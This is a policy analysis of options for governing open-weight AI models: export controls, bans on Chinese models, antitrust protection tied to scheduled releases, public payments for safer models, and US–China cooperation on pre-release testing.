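Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls still work, but only at the right chokepoints, and that all the plausible ones come before a model's weights are published. A government can restrict the machines that make advanced chips, the chips themselves, or foreign developers' access to rented computing. It can also restrict access to a closed model that others might distil, or require a licence before a developer sends unpublished weights abroad.

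Once a model is published, officials have no seller whose shipments they can stop. American export rules also generally exclude material that anyone can obtain. Removing that exclusion would force American developers to seek permission to publish, while foreign users would keep the copies they already have. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective", and that governments should instead assess each model's risks and choose a suitable form of release. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, adds that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

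The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that access to even a closed model is difficult to restrict by nationality. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls when Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to comparable abilities being available elsewhere. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 at the same time and advertised it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run.

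The order got Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, but this kind of pressure can't change a model that people have already downloaded.

Controls on physical goods are more promising. Another Just Security article says that restrictions on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays, though they can't determine who leads in AI. Slower training would lengthen the lag and give defenders more time, but it might also encourage open release. The Wire China (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers value open weights partly because they weaken American chip controls, and a shortage of computing power had already given Moonshot a reason to let other hosts run K3.

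### What a ban on foreign models would require

In July 2026, American officials were considering action against Chinese developers, as Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect countries that want control over their own technology.

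To ban foreign models, a government would first have to define them. A ban on weights published by Chinese companies would miss American products built on them, such as Cursor's Composer 2. A ban that included derivatives would cover most of the large open-weight models that American organisations published in 2026. The government would also have to decide how much retraining makes a model American. Cursor says its own training accounted for about three quarters of the computing used for Composer 2, so a rule based on computing power might treat it as American, while a rule based on the origin of the original weights would not.

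One possible tool is the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans can't supply with certain goods and technology without a licence. SiliconANGLE says that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers in 2025, and that this would effectively have barred American companies from using their models without permission. But listing a developer doesn't seem to stop American companies from using its models. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is already on the list, yet Hugging Face, an American company, used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate the attack on Hugging Face's systems. Banning such use would require explicit rules for companies that download, host or build on the models.

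The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House select committee on China, makes the political case for acting. The two chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products, and replacing one can take months.

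The same report, citing public accounts, says that the attacker who recently broke into several South Korean banks used a Chinese-made attack tool with a DeepSeek model. This example of misuse is more specific than the FBI's alert, but it does not support banning American companies from using DeepSeek, because the ban would not have applied to that attacker.

Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It blames the tariffs for higher prices, less choice and less innovation at home, while Chinese makers gained ground elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because a hidden flaw in a model could spread through many products, unlike a flaw in a car. Even with a U.S. ban, other countries would keep using Chinese models. Rio de Janeiro's city government, for example, published its own model based on Alibaba's Qwen the same week that the United States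 restricted Anthropic's.

A narrower policy would address the strongest concerns with fewer drawbacks. The government could keep models of unknown origin out of military and other critical systems, and require suppliers to disclose which base model they use. One of the House report's five groups of recommendations is titled "Know What Is Running". Disclosure would help a company replace a flawed model, whatever country it came from. It wouldn't show how dangerous the model is, so it complements a safety review but can't replace one.

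### Concentration of power

Restrictions can also leave too much power with a few closed developers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses have to rent essential technology that they can't inspect or change.

The debate over downloadable models is partly about how the law treats open and closed developers. A closed company can comply with licensing, export controls and liability rules because it controls who uses its model. An open-weight developer lacks that control and may face unpredictable claims over what strangers do with its model. If small models are exempt, a developer that passes the threshold suddenly takes on much greater legal risk, and may keep its model closed even if testing would have found it safe.

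The article therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It proposes allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only when strong evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It points out that harm often requires more than a model, which gives others a chance to prevent it. For example, companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders, and banks can block suspicious payments.

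Some of the article's evidence is out of date. Its claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages was defensible in August 2025, but attackers have since used AI in large campaigns, and GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox. The burden of proof still matters for biology, where the published tests mostly measure knowledge and nobody has shown that an open-weight model helped someone make a weapon. For hacking, officials now have enough evidence to justify testing, though not necessarily a ban.

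AI Frontiers would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release, with the results shared with government institutes and a documented decision about whether to publish the model. MacCarthy wants much the same first step, but they disagree about whether the government or the developer should decide after a bad result. AI Frontiers would leave that decision to the developer, which would restrict competition less but would let a reckless developer release a model despite alarming results.

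Open weights only partly remedy the concentration of power in AI, because they spread control over existing models more than control over how the technology develops. As the article admits, training a near-frontier model costs so much that few companies can do it. Anyone can keep using the last model Amazon or Moonshot published, but users still depend on those companies for the next one.

### Legal protection in return for releases

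The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the leading American developers the antitrust safe harbour they want, which would protect them from competition law when they cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the developers would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions pass independent risk evaluations.

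This protection covers antitrust claims but not liability for what users do with the weights. The institute thinks many developers choose Chinese models because American releases are too irregular to plan around. With a schedule, hosts could compete to sell recent American models, and the evaluation would take place before anyone could download them.

Letting rivals cooperate could also weaken competition. Companies that discuss how to stop distillation might agree on terms that keep out smaller developers, or learn about each other's prices. A narrow exemption would reduce this risk. "Capable" also needs a definition, since a company could meet its schedule with models too weak to be useful. Because cooperation is optional, a developer can decline the safe harbour and keep all its models closed.

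Lawmakers could address the liability concern raised in AI Frontiers with a separate law. The law could limit a developer's liability if the developer passed an outside test, tested an altered version of its model and reported the results. The limit would have to exclude developers that hid a known danger, or completing the paperwork would be enough to earn protection. Small developers would probably also need help paying for the tests.

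### The software industry's appeal

On 2 December 2026, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that the models lower AI costs and bring other benefits to companies across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

In August, the alliance set out its full position in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (BSA, 2026). It asks governments to publish guidance on checking where a model came from, keep public purchasing neutral and fund shared defensive tools. Its most important request is to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release", which would make a company responsible for how it uses and manages a model, however the developer released it.

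The alliance's members, which include OpenAI and Microsoft according to MLex, have a commercial interest in the outcome. Many build products with both open and closed models, so cheaper models lower their costs, and Microsoft also earns money from hosting. The alliance's cost argument may still be right, but its members' dependence on both kinds of model doesn't make it neutral, since they benefit from having as few restrictions as possible on either.

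Regulating conduct suits a bank or a software company, which regulators can identify and fine. It does little about an anonymous attacker, or about a developer that publishes a dangerous model but never uses it harmfully. Used alone, this approach would leave all three gaps in review open.

### Paying for safer American models

A government could help pay for safer open-weight models instead of restricting dangerous ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes an advance market commitment, in which the American government promises a fixed payment to any American developer whose open-weight model meets published standards for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars.

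Hedlin also proposes that government agencies favour secure American open-weight models for work that benefits from customisation or self-hosting. Leading closed developers could sell distillation rights, so that American open-weight developers could legally train on their outputs. The sales would recover some of the money that closed developers lose to secret distillation.

Others have proposed different kinds of support. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reported on a bill that would promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. According to AI News, the July letter on open weights asked for shared training data and more computing power for start-ups and researchers. Fortune (2026) says Nvidia and Microsoft led the letter.

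The main safety objection is that an attacker can ignore the safer model and use the old one. A better American model might also increase the danger if someone removes its safeguards. The government could reduce this risk by paying only for models that pass tests after deliberate tampering. Hedlin responds to the main objection by arguing that abandoning the market would leave the world with less safe Chinese models, and that the United States could share safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

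That reply depends on safety methods that work. Filtering training data looks promising for biological knowledge, but most of the hacking skill remained when Moonshot tried to filter it out. Amazon has also released Ergo without the payment Hedlin proposes, which weakens the argument that a large subsidy is needed because there is no American alternative. A payment for demonstrated safety would still make sense, because users of a free model have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people.

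### Using the lag to prepare defenders

These measures will miss some models, so governments also need to prepare for dangerous abilities to become freely available. Reviews of closed models can give early warning. If testers find a new hacking ability in a closed model on 1 January, a downloadable model may have it between 1 May and 1 August, given a lag of four to seven months. Officials could warn software makers at once, give more defenders access to the closed model and set deadlines for repairs.

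The American framework's tests are classified, so it can serve this purpose well only if officials share the practical findings. They could keep the tests secret and still tell browser makers which kinds of flaws a model can exploit.

Preparation also affects how much risk a society can accept. Tse and colleagues include "societal resilience" when setting their thresholds, so the same model could be safe enough to release in a well-defended society and too dangerous in a poorly defended one. They count screening of DNA orders and better cybersecurity as protection. But people anywhere can download published weights, so a model released in a country with good defences may cause harm in one without them.

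The July letter, which Microsoft hosts, argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. This is a good reason to give a hospital's security team a strong model, but that model needn't have open weights. Small organisations also need money and staff to fix their systems, and public funding for this would help whichever model attackers use.

### Which gaps each proposal would close

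| Proposal | Are open-weight models reviewed? | Are modified copies covered? | Are models just behind the best covered? | Main cost to competition and research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One review for all, enforced through hosts | Yes | Partly, if hosts can recognise them | Only with a fixed threshold | Delays, and compliance costs for small developers and hosts |
| Review scaled to added risk | Yes | Partly, through tests of altered versions | Poorly, without a limit on the total | Low for weaker models |
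| Tiered access | Yes | Yes, until the weights leak | With fixed thresholds | Fewer businesses and researchers get the weights |
| Export controls | No | No | No | Foreign researchers and customers lose access |
| Ban on Chinese models | No | Only with reliable records of origin | No | Fewer cheap alternatives and fewer models to study |
| Antitrust protection for scheduled releases | Yes, for companies that take part | Only if evaluators test them | Yes, if the evaluation uses fixed limits | Rivals may cooperate too closely |
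| Rules on conduct only | No | No | No | Very low |
| Public payment for safer models | Yes, for models seeking payment | Partly, through tampering tests | Yes | Unsubsidised developers may lose out |
| Preparing defenders | No | No, but it limits the damage they do | No, but it limits the damage they do | Very low |

A fixed threshold is the simplest way to bring models that trail the most capable ones under oversight. No proposal reliably covers modified copies of a model once its weights are public.

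### What depends on China

A single review process for all models, limits on total risk and tiered access would be badly incomplete without Chinese cooperation, because China's developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The United States can act alone to prepare defenders, pay for safer models or offer antitrust protection. Chip controls depend more on allies that make chipmaking equipment.

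MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could cooperate if they kept to narrow, technical matters, and notes that they already work together against scam centres and child-abuse networks. To give China a reason to agree, MacCarthy would make access to the American market depend on passing the review. Hedlin adds that an American safety proposal would look less like an attack on Chinese companies if the United States had strong open-weight models subject to the same rules.

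The Wire China also considers cooperation technically feasible without much trust. The two governments could, for instance, agree on the same tests for hacking and biology, run them on their own developers' models and exchange the results before release, without handing over unpublished weights. Each would have to trust the other's results only until the weights were public, when it could check them itself.

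China's position isn't settled. Webster notes that in a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping both encouraged open source and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Chinese officials might welcome rules against models that help criminals attack Chinese banks, but they would have little reason to accept rules that mainly slow Chinese companies. An American ban on Chinese models would also remove the market access that MacCarthy wants to use as leverage.
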